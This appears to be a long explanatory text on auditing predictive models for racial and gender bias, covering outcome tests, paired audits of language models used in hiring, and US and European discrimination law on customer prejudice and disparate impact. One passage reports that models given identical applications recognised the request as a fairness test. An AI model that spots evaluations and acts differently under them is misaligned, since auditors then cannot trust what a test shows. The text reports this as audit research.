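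Canay, Mogstad and Mountjoy (2020), in *On the Use of Outcome Tests for Detecting Bias in Decision Making*, object that even a gap between borderline Black and white defendants may not show bias. Suppose a judge tolerates a 40% risk from defendants who would lose a job in jail and a 20% risk from everyone else, whatever their race. If more of the white defendants have jobs, borderline white defendants will be riskier on average, and the test will show bias against Black defendants. The test is valid only if a judge's decisions depend on nothing except race and the risk of misconduct. Researchers can check this assumption, because it implies that borderline defendants get steadily riskier as judges get more lenient. Canay and colleagues note that the estimates from Miami and Philadelphia do not appear to follow this pattern.

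Hull disagrees with Canay and colleagues about what bias is. The law tells bail judges to weigh misconduct, so in Hull's account a judge who also weighs defendants' jobs has departed from the mandate, and the test correctly detects this. Canay and colleagues call a judge unbiased if race does not change the benefit the judge sees in releasing someone, so a judge who gives jobs the same weight for every defendant is unbiased. Before running the test, an auditor has to decide which factors the decision-maker may consider.

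A model is easier to audit this way than a judge because its predictions and cutoff are on record. The auditor can take workers from each group with a predicted rating of about 4.5 stars and compare the ratings they go on to receive. This is a calibration check at the cutoff, so it has the same weakness as calibration. If customers rate group B's work lower than it deserves, borderline workers in both groups will average 4.5 stars and the model will pass, even though the B workers' repairs would have earned 4.7 from fair customers. Hull's scheme would still class this model as biased, because it counts decision-makers who accurately predict an outcome other than the one in the mandate, along with those who hold false beliefs.

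Bail data may have the same flaw, because an arrest depends on the police as well as the defendant. If police arrest Black defendants more often for the same conduct, borderline Black defendants were even less dangerous than the records suggest, and the true bias is larger than 18 points. Canay and colleagues add that errors in measuring misconduct can invalidate the test even when the errors are unrelated to race.

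### Identical applications under different names

Paired audits avoid the problem of outcomes because they don't use them. The auditor sends two applications that differ only in a signal of the trait and compares the responses. In the best-known example, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan (2004) answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with invented résumés. Applicants with distinctively white names got 50% more call-backs than those with distinctively Black names, a gap of about 3.2 percentage points. Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters (2022) sent about 83,000 applications to 108 of the largest American companies, and a distinctively Black name lowered the contact rate by 2.1 percentage points, according to *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026).

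Because the researchers assigned the names, unrecorded differences between the applicants cannot explain these gaps. Each gap is the effect of the name on that decision. The four employers who value the same applicant at 55 for different reasons would all produce the same gap. Bertrand and Mullainathan also found that a better résumé helped applicants with white names much more than those with Black names. Kitahara and Yamaguchi take this as a sign that employers use the name to guess at ability, but an employer who dislikes Black applicants and stops reading at the name would produce the same pattern.

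An auditor can run the test exactly on a model by changing the race or name on a plumber's profile and predicting again. The result is the same whether customers marked group B down for equal work or group B did worse work, because both histories produce the same model. The test does help identify a real effect, such as that of experience. If a plumber's prediction is lower only because of inexperience, changing the race or name won't change it.

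An audit that changes only the applicant's name can find no gap even when average predictions differ by group. If the platform deletes race and names but keeps postcodes, changing the name has no effect, but group B's average prediction is still lower. Bohren, Hull and Imas designed their iterated audit to measure disadvantages that an application already contains.

### Auditing language models

Employers now use language models to screen applicants, and researchers apply the paired audit to these models almost unchanged. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave each of fourteen models 24,024 pairs of profiles, using 6,006 real job postings. The profiles in each pair differed only in the name, and the model answered yes or no on whether to call the applicant back.

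GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, gave a yes to white names 2.12 percentage points more often than to Black names. It chose only the white name in 953 pairs and only the Black name in 443. None of the thirteen models released in 2024 or later significantly favoured white names. Nine significantly favoured Black names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, though two of those results could be due to chance given the number of models tested. The other four showed no clear gap. On gender, GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men and most later models favoured women.

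Only one model came from 2023, so the contrast between generations depends heavily on it. The later models' gaps are still informative, because a model that had simply copied employers' preferences would not favour the names that employers call back less. Gao and colleagues suspect that the training developers use to adjust a model's behaviour after it has learned from text first overshot and then moved towards neutrality. If so, the gaps resemble those produced when a designer sets a different cutoff for each group. The audit cannot confirm this because it measures only the finished model.

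Chupilkin (2026), in *White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models*, explicitly told 18 models each applicant's race, sex and education. With finances or work records held fixed, Black applicants scored 0.9 to 1.6 points higher than white applicants on a 100-point scale, depending on whether the application was for credit, a job or a flat. Chupilkin does not determine the cause, but lists training on human feedback, learned associations and the way models fill in missing information as possible explanations.

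Other audits found differences in the opposite direction. Keita and colleagues gave five mostly older models 2,484 résumés, each in male and female versions with the same work history, and asked for a salary estimate. Every model gave the male versions more, by 1 to 2.8%. The male versions also used adjectives such as "decisive" for the applicant, and the female versions used ones such as "empathetic". Where the researchers could detect an effect of the name, title and pronouns, it accounted for between a third and three-fifths of the gap, and the adjectives accounted for the rest. Kitahara and Yamaguchi varied the job advertisement instead, and found that six small models recommended women less strongly for jobs advertised in competitive, dominant language.

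Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested how much of this disagreement comes from the audits themselves. An earlier study of charitable aid had found that models favoured minority applicants when rating them one at a time but penalized some of them when ranking applicants side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The models rated single applications, made yes-or-no decisions, or ranked four candidates.

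The reversal did not appear, and none of the 36 planned comparisons between groups was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Being first on the list raised a candidate by 0.11 places, a standardized effect of 0.094. The largest standardized demographic effect on the rankings was 0.049. Position matters at least about as much as race, though the margins of error are too wide to say it matters more, and a careless audit could mistake one effect for the other.

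The researchers also gave the models four applications that were identical except for the names. The models ranked them all equal every time and, when asked what the request was for, usually called it a test of fairness. They did the same when the applications differed only in a hobby, so the ties show little about how the models treat race. When the researchers disguised the test by varying the candidates' quality, the models said, unprompted, that it was a fairness test only 2% of the time. Rewording the instructions at first seemed to lower Black applicants' ratings by 0.32 points, but the Black names in that batch were attached to weaker applications. When the researchers compared applications of similar quality, the effect was 0.01 points.

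The study could reliably detect differences of about a quarter of a standard deviation or more, so it may have missed smaller ones. Whether or not an audit finds a gap, its result may not hold for a hiring tool that uses a different question, format or model.

### Evidence that separates the cases

To find the cause, an auditor needs information that the ratings do not contain, and the most useful is a measure of quality that does not depend on customers' opinions. Repeat faults provide such a measure for the home-repair platform. Researchers have also compared patients' ratings of doctors with objective measures of care. Better performance went with higher satisfaction for white male doctors, but women and minority doctors got lower ratings for the same level of service (UBC Reports, 2009). The same researchers showed people videos of a shop clerk helping a customer, and viewers rated a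 white male clerk's service 19% higher than that of a Black man or a white woman who performed similarly.

The doctors' results suggest that prejudice need not lower everyone's score by the same amount. If good work earns less credit for one group, the best workers in that group lose the most, so adding 0.2 stars back to every rating would be the wrong correction.

A second kind of evidence comes from giving the model more information. Laouénan and Rathelot found that price gaps on Airbnb shrink as reviews accumulate, which identified missing information as a cause, but with a model the choice of information matters. If the platform adds more past ratings for each worker, two workers with the same long record will get nearly the same prediction whichever group they belong to, even if customers are prejudiced, because the prejudice has already lowered group B's ratings. The auditor should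 add measured quality instead, such as fault rates. If the model has been relying on a group average in place of quality, race will then stop affecting its predictions. If customers dock group B for equally good repairs, the model will still predict 0.2 stars less for a B worker with the same fault rate as an A worker. Some of that gap could reflect things that fault rates miss, such as punctuality.

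Third, the platform could measure customers' beliefs by asking a sample of them, before the plumber arrives, what standard of repair they expect. It could then tell half of them that inspectors find no difference between the groups' repairs. If the gap in ratings closes for that half, customers had been marking B plumbers down because of a false belief. If it stays, they either dislike group B or do not believe the inspectors.

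The fourth is variation among customers. Bad repairs should lower everyone's ratings, whereas prejudice differs from person to person. Suppose a dispatcher sends plumbers out in rotation, so that every kind of customer gets the same mix of plumbers. If customers from group A rate B plumbers 0.3 stars below A plumbers, and customers from group B rate the two equally, repair quality cannot explain the difference between the customers. Some of them are responding to race, but we can't tell from the ratings alone whether A customers are taking stars off or B customers are adding them.

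Economists use the same idea with police officers of different races. Simoiu and colleagues note that it cannot detect a prejudice that every group of officers shares. For example, a test of this kind found no bias in Arnold and colleagues' data on bail judges, even though Black and white judges were both biased against Black defendants.

An employer can also hold the customers fixed and vary the manager. *Discrimination in Hiring* (Benson, Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn, 2023) compares the sales of 48,755 new staff at an American retailer by the race of the worker and the manager. A manager who dislikes a group will hire only its strongest applicants, so those hires should sell more on average. A manager who is better at judging applicants of their own race will make fewer mistakes when hiring them, so those hires' sales should vary less. Shoppers' prejudice can lower a Black salesperson's sales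 under any manager, so comparing managers largely removes its effect.

The most direct approach is to experiment on the customers themselves. *Customer Discrimination in the Workplace* (Becker Friedman Institute, 2023) describes an experiment at an online travel agency with offices across sub-Saharan Africa. It covered sales agents' chats with more than 2,000 customers from 70 countries, and the researchers had the sales records and transcripts, including any bargaining or harassment. A platform could run its own version by randomly changing the agent name that customers see while the same agent does the same work.

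The table shows what each test would find on the home-repair platform if race or a first name were among the model's inputs.

| Test | Copied customer prejudice | Accurate group inference | Mistaken belief | Real effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection-rate ratio | Disparity | Disparity | Disparity | Disparity |
| Calibration, using ratings | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Equal error rates, using ratings | Often fails | Often fails | Often fails | Often fails |
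| Borderline workers compared, using ratings | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Borderline workers compared, using measured quality | Fails | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Paired audit | Gap | Gap | Gap | No gap if both profiles list the same experience |
| Measured quality added to the inputs | Effect of race remains | Effect of race disappears | Effect of race disappears | Prediction still follows the worker's own quality |
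| Customers told the true quality | Gap closes if they were mistaken, stays if they dislike group B | No change | No change | No change |
| Ratings compared between kinds of customer | Gap differs | Same gap | Same gap | Same gap |

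## Why the law refuses customers' prejudice as an excuse

For more than fifty years, American courts have refused to accept customers' prejudice as an excuse from employers who knew about it. Suppose an audit shows that customers rate group B's plumbers 0.2 stars lower for equally good repairs. The platform could offer the same excuse, saying that it has nothing against group B and is only giving customers what they want. Courts have decided very little about employers whose models learned the prejudice from ratings.

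### Two airlines and a nursing home

Title VII forbids employers to reject, fire or otherwise treat people worse "because of" their race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. A worker who claims disparate treatment must show that the trait was a motivating factor in the decision, but need not show that it was the only factor or that the employer acted out of dislike. An accurate group average is not a defence. In *Manhart* (1978), the Supreme Court ruled against a Los Angeles utility that made women pay more than men into its pension fund because women live longer. The utility's figures were correct, but the Court held that Title VII protects each woman as an individual, and many women die younger than the average man.

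Pan American World Airways used to hire only women as cabin attendants, and Celio Diaz sued after it turned him down. The airline argued that passengers overwhelmingly preferred women, and the trial judge accepted that women were better at reassuring people during a flight. Title VII lets an employer hire by sex, religion or national origin if the job requires it, an exception called a "bona fide occupational qualification". In *Diaz v. Pan American World Airways* (1971), the appeals court held that sex qualifies only if hiring both sexes would undermine the essence of the business. The court reasoned that an airline's essential business is to carry people safely, and that a soothing cabin is incidental to that. It thought it would be "totally anomalous" to let passengers' prejudices decide the case, because Congress had passed the Act largely to overcome such prejudices.

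Ten years later, Southwest Airlines argued that feminine appeal was its business. It hired only women as flight attendants and ticket agents, and advertised itself to its mostly male business travellers as the airline of love. In *Wilson v. Southwest Airlines* (1981), a federal judge in Texas accepted that this image had helped the company succeed, but ruled that Southwest could not refuse to hire men, because it sold transport, which men could provide just as well. The judge would have allowed women-only hiring for a job whose main service was sexual entertainment.

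Brenda Chaney, a Black nursing assistant in Indiana, worked from a daily sheet noting that one resident wanted no Black assistants. She once found that resident on the floor and had to search the building for a white colleague to help. The nursing home argued that residents have a legal right to choose who cares for them. In *Chaney v. Plainfield Healthcare Center* (2010), the appeals court replied that residents may hire their own carers, but their right to choose does not let an employer assign staff by race. The home could have told residents before admitting them that it did not discriminate.

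### The exceptions

Flake (2018), in *When Should Employers Be Liable for Factoring Biased Customer Feedback*, groups the exceptions courts have allowed into privacy, safety and authenticity. Hospitals have hired only women as nurses in obstetrics units, and an airport security agency reserved a third of its screening jobs for women, because passengers object less to a search by someone of their own sex. A theatre can require that a woman play Cinderella. But customers' comfort is not always enough. Marriott refused to hire a male massage therapist because its clients preferred women, and a court declined to dismiss the resulting claim.

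Congress left race and colour out of Title VII's exception for bona fide occupational qualifications. A few judges have suggested in passing that a producer could consider race when casting a historical figure, and Flake thinks a theatre could insist on a Black actor to play Ray Charles. A film studio whose model finds that white leads sell more tickets cannot make that argument under Title VII, though it might argue that casting is protected speech.

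### A preference that nobody stated

Pan Am, Southwest and the nursing home all sorted workers by sex or race themselves. A platform that trains a model on star ratings may never do so. If race is an input, the model's formula is direct evidence of disparate treatment. Harned and Wallach, in *Stretching Human Laws to Apply to Machines* (2020), point out that this makes discrimination easier to detect in a model than in a manager, who knows not to mention race.

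If the platform deletes race, the model can still use proxies. Harned and Wallach describe a hiring model that Xerox bought in 2012 and that did not receive applicants' race. One of its best predictors of how long a new employee would stay was the distance between home and office. Because that distance can reveal race, Xerox had to withhold it from the model.

An employer who guesses applicants' race from their postcodes and rejects them for it has discriminated intentionally. Intent is harder to find when a training algorithm selected postcode as a predictor. In the usual procedure, the worker shows that the employer treated a similar person of another race better, the employer gives an innocent reason, and the worker tries to prove that this reason is a pretext. "We keep the workers with the highest predicted ratings" is true, so the worker will struggle to prove that it is a pretext, but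 has a better chance of arguing that the employer is responsible for the prejudice of the people who gave the ratings.

### Answering for the customer

In Flake's main example, a clinic has to lay off a doctor and chooses Melanie Flowers, whose patients gave her the lowest scores. If patients wrote sexist remarks on their forms and the clinic knew, *Diaz* and *Chaney* suggest it is liable.

If patients marked her down on purpose and the clinic did not know, the closest precedent is *Staub v. Proctor Hospital* (2011). Staub's supervisors resented his Army Reserve duties and made complaints that led a personnel officer, who did not share their hostility, to fire him. The Supreme Court held that an employer is liable if a supervisor acts out of such hostility, intending to get the worker fired, and causes the firing. Patients are not supervisors, but Flake argues that an employer who lets customers'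 scores decide has made them something close to agents.

If the patients do not realize that they are prejudiced, nobody intended to discriminate. But in *Thomas v. Eastman Kodak* (1999), one appeals court held that a manager's unconscious stereotyping can be disparate treatment. Thomas could show that her scores fell when a new supervisor arrived, and that the supervisor rated her white colleagues higher. Flowers cannot make this comparison, because different patients rated each doctor.

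Flake proposes a negligence rule, under which an employer would be liable if it knew or should have known that customer feedback was prejudiced and did not respond reasonably. Courts already apply a similar rule when customers harass staff, and sometimes in other cases. In one case, a staffing agency removed a receptionist at a client's request without asking why, although it normally investigated such requests. An appeals court let her age discrimination claim continue because the agency perhaps should have known the client's reason.

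Cunningham-Parmeter (2023), in *Discrimination by Algorithm*, would go further where workers are fired automatically for falling below a cutoff. Uber typically averages a driver's last 500 rated trips, according to Rosenblat and colleagues, so one passenger who gives one star instead of five can lower a driver's average from 4.604 to 4.596, below a cutoff of 4.6. Cunningham-Parmeter argues that Uber has in effect given this passenger a manager's power to fire, and that an employer is automatically liable when a manager fires someone out of prejudice. Where scores only inform a human decision, the employer would be liable only if it was itself at fault, for example by adopting prejudiced scores uncritically.

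Charles Sullivan, reviewing the article on the legal site Jotwell, finds automatic liability hard to justify because every other low rating in the driver's average contributed to the dismissal as much as the prejudiced one. He also asks whether a firm would be liable for a prejudiced rating its audits had missed. Replying to critics, Cunningham-Parmeter writes of firms that fail to correct identifiable patterns, which is closer to Flake's rule than to automatic liability.

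| What the employer knew about the rating | Existing law, as Flake reads it | Flake's negligence rule | Cunningham-Parmeter's rule for automatic cutoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knew it was prejudiced | Liable | Liable unless it responded reasonably | Liable |
| Could have found out but did not look | Uncertain | Liable | Liable |
| Could not reasonably have found out | Probably not liable | Not liable | Liable if the worker proves the prejudice |

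### What knowledge changes

Existing law gives firms a reason not to check whether customers' ratings are biased. According to Cunningham-Parmeter, Uber does not collect data on its drivers' race, so it cannot easily learn whether passengers give some groups lower ratings. Yet a firm could hardly claim that the possibility never occurred to it. Benjamin Sachs, a professor of labour law, cites a study of New Haven taxis in which white drivers received average tips of 20.3% and Black drivers 12.6%. Such evidence gives a firm a reason to check its ratings, but does not identify which ones reflect prejudice.

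The home-repair platform knows about the disparity once it has seen its own audit, but knowledge may not amount to intent. In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), a constitutional case, the Supreme Court upheld Massachusetts's preference for veterans in state jobs, although nearly all veterans were men. The Court held that intent means choosing a policy because of its effect on a group, not merely in spite of it. The platform could say that it keeps its cutoff in spite of the effect on group B, because ratings are a cheap way to check quality. A plumber could answer that Pan Am also meant men no harm and only wanted to please its passengers. But Pan Am chose its staff by sex, whereas the platform applies one cutoff to everyone.

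### Uber in court

Rosenblat and colleagues assumed that Uber was not deliberately serving passengers' prejudice, so they expected drivers to claim disparate impact. They thought such claims would probably fail, because Uber classes drivers as independent contractors, can defend ratings as related to the job, and holds all the data. They doubted that Uber could use the immunity websites have for users' posts, because Uber designs the rating system and asks for the ratings.

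Thomas Liu, an Asian driver from Hawaii, brought both kinds of claim. *Uber sued by non-white drivers alleging race-biased ratings lead to firings* (Eidelson, 2020) reports his allegation that Uber knew passengers were prone to discriminate and kept using their ratings. The judge dismissed the case in March 2021 but let Liu amend it. According to *Uber Discriminates Against Minority Drivers by Relying on Star Ratings*, the judge could "readily imagine" both claims succeeding, though the intentional claim would depend on how much Uber knew about any racial disparity.

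Liu returned to court with a survey of 20,000 drivers, but the judge again found both claims inadequate, as Bloomberg Law's *Uber Again Wins Race Bias Class Action Dismissal in California* (2022) reports. In a later ruling, *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss*, he explained that Liu's allegations about prejudiced ratings did not establish that Uber dropped non-white drivers more often. The appeals court agreed, as Eslinger (2024) reports in *9th Circ. Won't Revive Ex-Uber Driver's Bias Suit*. The EEOC (2023) had told that court that Liu's allegations were sufficient. After the ruling, the EEOC (2024) objected that the court had demanded data on actual conditions, although a claim at this stage needs only facts from which a court can reasonably infer liability.

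The judge's logic is sound, since non-white drivers might give better service and so stay on the platform despite prejudiced ratings. But Uber has the records of which drivers it dropped, and nobody outside the company can link those records to race without a survey like Liu's.

Workers rarely learn who rated them, so it is even harder to prove that a single rating was prejudiced. Cunningham-Parmeter thinks firms could find prejudiced customers in their own records, because one person may rate dozens of drivers a year. Suppose a customer has rated 12 plumbers from each group and given seven low ratings, six of them to group B. If the low ratings fell at random, at least six would go to group B about 3.4% of the time. That might help persuade a court, but a platform that screened 10,000 fair customers with similar records would wrongly flag about 340 of them. These errors do little harm if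 the platform only ignores the flagged customers' ratings, as Cunningham-Parmeter suggests. But screening would miss a milder and more common prejudice. If every customer takes one star off one group B job in five, no customer's record stands out, but group B still loses 0.2 stars on average.

Title VII covers only employees, so Sachs points out that Uber's liability depends first on whether it is legally an employer. Minnesota's law may also protect contractors, and a federal statute from 1866, now known as Section 1981, forbids racial discrimination in contracts generally. But Section 1981 covers only intentional discrimination, and the worker must prove that race made the difference.

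### Using race to remove its influence

A firm that corrects its ratings for customers' prejudice can face a discrimination claim from workers whose ratings it did not raise. Rosenblat and colleagues suggest that a platform could raise the ratings of groups that customers mark down. But adding 0.2 stars to every group B plumber's average would treat plumbers differently by race, even if the reason were good. Since 1991, Title VII has also forbidden employers to adjust scores on employment tests by race when hiring or promoting, though it is unclear whether a star rating counts as a test score. Ignoring ratings from prejudiced customers is safer because it applies to every worker they rated.

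The leading case is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven gave its firefighters promotion exams, and no Black candidate scored high enough for immediate promotion. Fearing a disparate impact lawsuit, the city threw the results out, and white firefighters and one Hispanic firefighter sued. The Supreme Court held that discarding the results because of race was disparate treatment. An employer may discard results for that reason only if it has strong evidence that keeping them would make it liable for disparate impact. The Court added that, before giving a test, employers may still consider how to design it to give people of every race a fair chance.

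Harned and Wallach recommend giving a model data on race during training but not when it scores people, as Pope and Sydnor's method does by averaging race. Harned and Wallach compare this with audits that the law already accepts. American employers with 100 or more staff report their employees' race and sex to the EEOC, and universities collect similar data about applicants. The comparison is weaker than they suggest, because using race in training changes the scores, while an audit does not change past decisions.

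The better argument is that everyone with the same record gets the same score. In the version of the home-repair platform where customers dock group B 0.1 stars, a plumber with 10 years' experience scores 4.575 if the platform deletes race before training, and 4.55 if it trains with race and then averages it. With a cutoff of 4.56, this plumber gets work only under the first method, whichever group they belong to. A group A plumber could still object that the platform chose the second method to help group B, because more of group A has long experience. *Ricci* gives that objection some force if the platform switches methods after seeing who would lose. The platform would have a stronger defense if it chose the method before scoring anyone, in order to predict the quality of repairs. In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), the Supreme Court confirmed that members of a majority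 group need no extra evidence to bring a Title VII claim.

Pauline Kim, a law professor, reads Title VII as letting employers use race in a model to reduce bias. Harned and Wallach call this reading unconventional and think using race to score people is too risky.

### Customers' wishes in European law

The European Court of Justice has also refused to let customers' wishes justify discrimination. The director of Feryn, a Belgian firm that installed garage doors, said publicly that he would not hire immigrants because customers did not want them in their homes. No rejected applicant came forward, so a Belgian equality body sued. In 2008 the Court held that the statement was itself direct discrimination, the European counterpart of disparate treatment, because it would deter people from applying. The firm then had to prove that its actual hiring did not match the statement. When a model marks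 applicants down, they may never learn of it, because no one makes a public statement like the director's.

A French IT company dismissed Asma Bougnaoui, an engineer, because she would not remove her headscarf after a client asked for "no veil" next time. In 2017 the Court held that a genuine occupational requirement has to come from the nature of the work, not from a client's wishes. On the same day, in *Achbita*, it held that a general ban on visible religious signs is not direct discrimination, and that an employer may be able to justify one as a policy of neutrality. A company may therefore be able to ban headscarves through a general rule, even though it may not do so because a client asks.

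Two other European rulings are relevant to predictive models. In *CHEZ* (2015), the Court held that a non-Roma shopkeeper could claim discrimination after a Bulgarian electricity company put meters out of reach in the mostly Roma district where she had her shop. A group A plumber whose rating drops because of a mostly group B postcode could make a similar argument. In *Danfoss* (1989), the Court held that if a pay system is completely opaque and women earn less on average, the employer must prove that the system does not discriminate. That rule would ease the problem that defeated Liu, although a worker would still need the average earnings of men and women.

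European law is looser than Title VII in one respect, because its exception for genuine occupational requirements can cover race.

### Height, weight and appearance

Whether an employer may act on customers' taste for good looks depends mostly on where the work is. These are the main places that protect some aspect of appearance:

| Place | What the law protects |
|---|---|
| Michigan | Height and weight |
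| New York City, San Francisco and Binghamton, New York | Height and weight |
| Washington, D.C.; Madison, Wisconsin; Urbana, Illinois | Personal appearance |
| Santa Cruz, California | Height, weight and physical characteristics beyond a person's control |
| Washington State | Obesity, as a disability |
| France | Physical appearance |
| Belgium | Physical characteristics |
| Victoria, Australia | Physical features |

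Under the District of Columbia's Human Rights Act, customers' preferences cannot justify a discriminatory practice as a business necessity, so a restaurant there cannot defend a hiring model that favours good-looking waiters by showing that diners tip them more.

In most of the United States, the same restaurant could lawfully use that model unless the model also depended on a protected trait. If the restaurant demands good looks only from women, a rejected woman has a sex discrimination claim, and the restaurant cannot defend itself by citing diners' preferences.

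## Disparate impact: when accuracy justifies unequal results

A worker may have a disparate impact claim without proof that anyone meant to discriminate, unless the employer can justify the practice that caused the disparity. An employer that uses a predictive model will usually argue that its predictions are accurate. This defense is stronger for some causes of a racial gap than for others, but since 2025 the federal government has argued that accuracy should nearly always be enough.

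### From Griggs to three steps

Duke Power, an American electricity company, once segregated its jobs by race. It began requiring a written test on the day Title VII took effect, according to a footnote in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. It also required a high school diploma. Both requirements shut out more Black than white workers, and neither had much to do with doing the job well. The lower courts found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court ruled against the company in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971) because Title VII also forbids practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation."

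In 1989 the Court made these claims harder to win. *Wards Cove* concerned an Alaskan salmon cannery where most cannery workers were not white and most other staff were. The Court held that workers must identify the particular practice behind such a gap, and that they must also prove the practice unjustified. Congress reversed the second holding in the Civil Rights Act of 1991, which wrote disparate impact into Title VII. A claim now has three steps:

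1. The worker proves that a particular practice causes a disparate impact by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.
2. The employer proves that its practice is related to the position being filled and meets the standard of "business necessity".
3. If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by proving that it refuses to adopt an alternative practice with a smaller impact.

The home-repair platform keeps about 91% of group A and 50% of group B, so a group B plumber who counts as an employee could easily show a disparity (the ratio is far below four-fifths). The plumber would also have to identify the practice that caused it. The 1991 Act lets a worker treat a whole decision process as one practice if its parts cannot be separated for analysis, so the plumber could challenge the model and its cutoff together, without showing which of the model's many parameters caused the disparity.

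The platform might reply that its customers caused the gap, but its own cutoff denies work to people with low ratings. Duke Power could have made a similar argument, because it did not run the schools that left fewer Black applicants with diplomas, but its own rule denied jobs to applicants without diplomas.

### The platform's defence in each case

At the second step, an employer usually relies on a validation study, which checks whether a selection procedure predicts job performance. The Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978, explain how to conduct one. For a predictive model, the employer would normally compare past predictions with people's later job performance and report the correlation.

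The defence is strongest when the trait has a real effect on the work. If group B's plumbers have fewer years in the trade, and less experienced plumbers do worse repairs, a model that relies on experience is plainly job-related. A plumber could still challenge the cutoff. *Lanning v. SEPTA* (1999) concerned a timed run that Philadelphia's transit authority required of police applicants. The appeals court held that a cutoff with a disparate impact must measure the minimum the job requires. Showing that fitter officers are better officers was not enough, though the authority later justified its cutoff. By that standard, the platform would have to show that a plumber who deserves 4.4 stars does unacceptable repairs, not just slightly worse ones than a 4.6-star plumber.

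If the model relies on an accurate group average, the third step matters most. An employer that feeds race into the model cannot use the business necessity defence, because the 1991 Act does not allow it against intentional discrimination, but an employer whose model reaches the same result through proxies can use it. In the example of two groups with equal skill and a less reliable test for group B, a cutoff of 60 admits 13% of group A and 8% of group B. A supervised trial repair that was as reliable for group B as the test is for group A would admit 13% of both groups and raise the average skill of the admitted group B workers from about 63 to 64.5. The rejected plumber would offer the trial repair as the alternative, and the platform would object to its cost.

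Validation should catch a mistaken belief about a group's average, but a study that reports only the correlation between estimates and true skill can miss it. Consider the employer who thinks that group B averages 40 when it really averages 50, and suppose that the groups are the same size and that skill has a standard deviation of 10 in each. The employer's estimates correlate with true skill at 0.76, barely below the 0.77 they would reach with the right average. Comparing the groups exposes the error, because their average estimates are 15 points apart while their average skills differ by 10. Under the 1978 guidelines, a procedure is unfair if its score gaps do not match gaps in job performance, and employers should check for this where they have enough data.

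Once the worker has found the error, correcting the average is an almost ideal alternative because it costs nothing, shrinks the gap and improves the employer's decisions.

### Whether the outcome must be free of bias

Customer prejudice that a model has copied is the hardest of the four to fit into the steps. Suppose customers rate group B 0.2 stars lower for equally good repairs. The platform's predictions closely match its ratings, and ratings matter to its business because customers who give low ratings may not come back.

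On one view, accuracy is enough to justify the unequal results. The platform did not create its customers' prejudice, and it loses business to it just as it would to bad work. A rule requiring an unbiased outcome would also be hard to limit. Schools, families, banks and past employers have all affected how well people perform, so a strict judge could reject any measure of performance, even the quality of a plumber's repairs if firms had refused to take that plumber as an apprentice.

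The opposing view is that the statute requires a practice to be related to the position, and a plumber's position is to mend pipes. If a correlation with ratings were enough, the platform's defence would get stronger as its customers became more prejudiced. Suppose workers' average ratings have a standard deviation of 0.15 stars within each group. If customers' prejudice lowers group B's ratings by 0.1 stars, the correlation between race and ratings is 0.32. If it lowers them by 0.4 stars, the correlation is 0.80, and any input that reveals race looks like a better predictor.

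Older law tends to support the opposing view. In *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975), a paper mill had tried to validate its tests against supervisors' rankings of their workers. The Supreme Court rejected the study partly because nobody could tell what the supervisors had been judging. Under the 1978 guidelines, employers should examine performance measures for anything that would unfairly alter a group's scores, and take special care where groups differ. A star rating that anonymous customers give for unstated reasons is open to the same objection as the supervisors' rankings.

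A workable test would be whether the outcome records what workers did or how other people feel about them. A leaking joint records the plumber's work, even if someone else is to blame for the plumber's poor training, but a star lost for being Black records the customer's prejudice. This test mostly settles the case of the home-repair platform, which uses ratings to stand in for repair quality and could measure repeat faults instead.

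The lamp shop does not have that option, because it really does want sales. To justify a model that rejects B applicants, it would have to tell the court that shoppers avoid B salespeople, and courts have rejected customer preference as an excuse since the 1970s. Even the Office of Legal Counsel, which wants a much easier defence for employers, states that basing employment decisions on customers' racial preferences is intentional discrimination. An owner who proves why the predictions are accurate therefore comes close to admitting intentional discrimination, which is a more serious violation.

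### Searching for a fairer model

Most sets of records allow many models that predict about equally well, because their inputs overlap. A model that loses the postcode can often recover the same accuracy from certificates and years in the trade. Models that tie on accuracy can still reject different people. Suppose the platform trains three, with these results:

| Model | Typical error in predicting ratings | Group A kept | Group B kept | Ratio |
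|---|---|---|---|---|
| All inputs | 0.31 stars | 91% | 50% | 0.55 |
| Without postcode | 0.31 stars | 88% | 58% | 0.66 |
| Without postcode or first name | 0.32 stars | 85% | 68% | 0.80 |

The platform would struggle to justify the first model once it knew about the second, which is as accurate and keeps more of group B. The third model makes slightly larger errors, so a court would have to decide whether an alternative must be exactly as accurate.

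The Office of Legal Counsel thinks an alternative practice must be as effective as the employer's own, taking cost into account, and that the employer should win if the alternative's cost or effectiveness is "reasonably debatable". It cites *Wards Cove* for considering cost. But the 1991 Act ties the meaning of an alternative practice to the law as it stood on 4 June 1989, the day before the Court decided that case. *Wards Cove* took the point about cost from a 1988 opinion, which partly answers this objection, though only four justices had joined that part of the opinion.

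Comparing models by accuracy also brings back the problem of the biased outcome. Suppose ratings of single jobs vary around each group's average with a standard deviation of 0.8 stars, and customers rate group B 0.2 stars lower for equal work. When tested on ratings, a model that reproduces this gap has a typical error of 0.80 stars. A model that predicts the same rating for both groups, which correctly reflects the equal quality of their repairs, has a typical error of 0.81, so the fairer model looks less effective. An expert who tested both models on repeat faults would reach the opposite conclusion, which means the choice of test outcome may decide the case.

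Some apparent improvements are luck. If a model keeps half of all group B workers, the share it keeps in a sample of 500 varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 2 points. Anyone who tries 200 unrelated models of this kind on the same sample and picks the one that keeps the most group B workers will overestimate its rate by about 6 points, and will need new records to measure it accurately.

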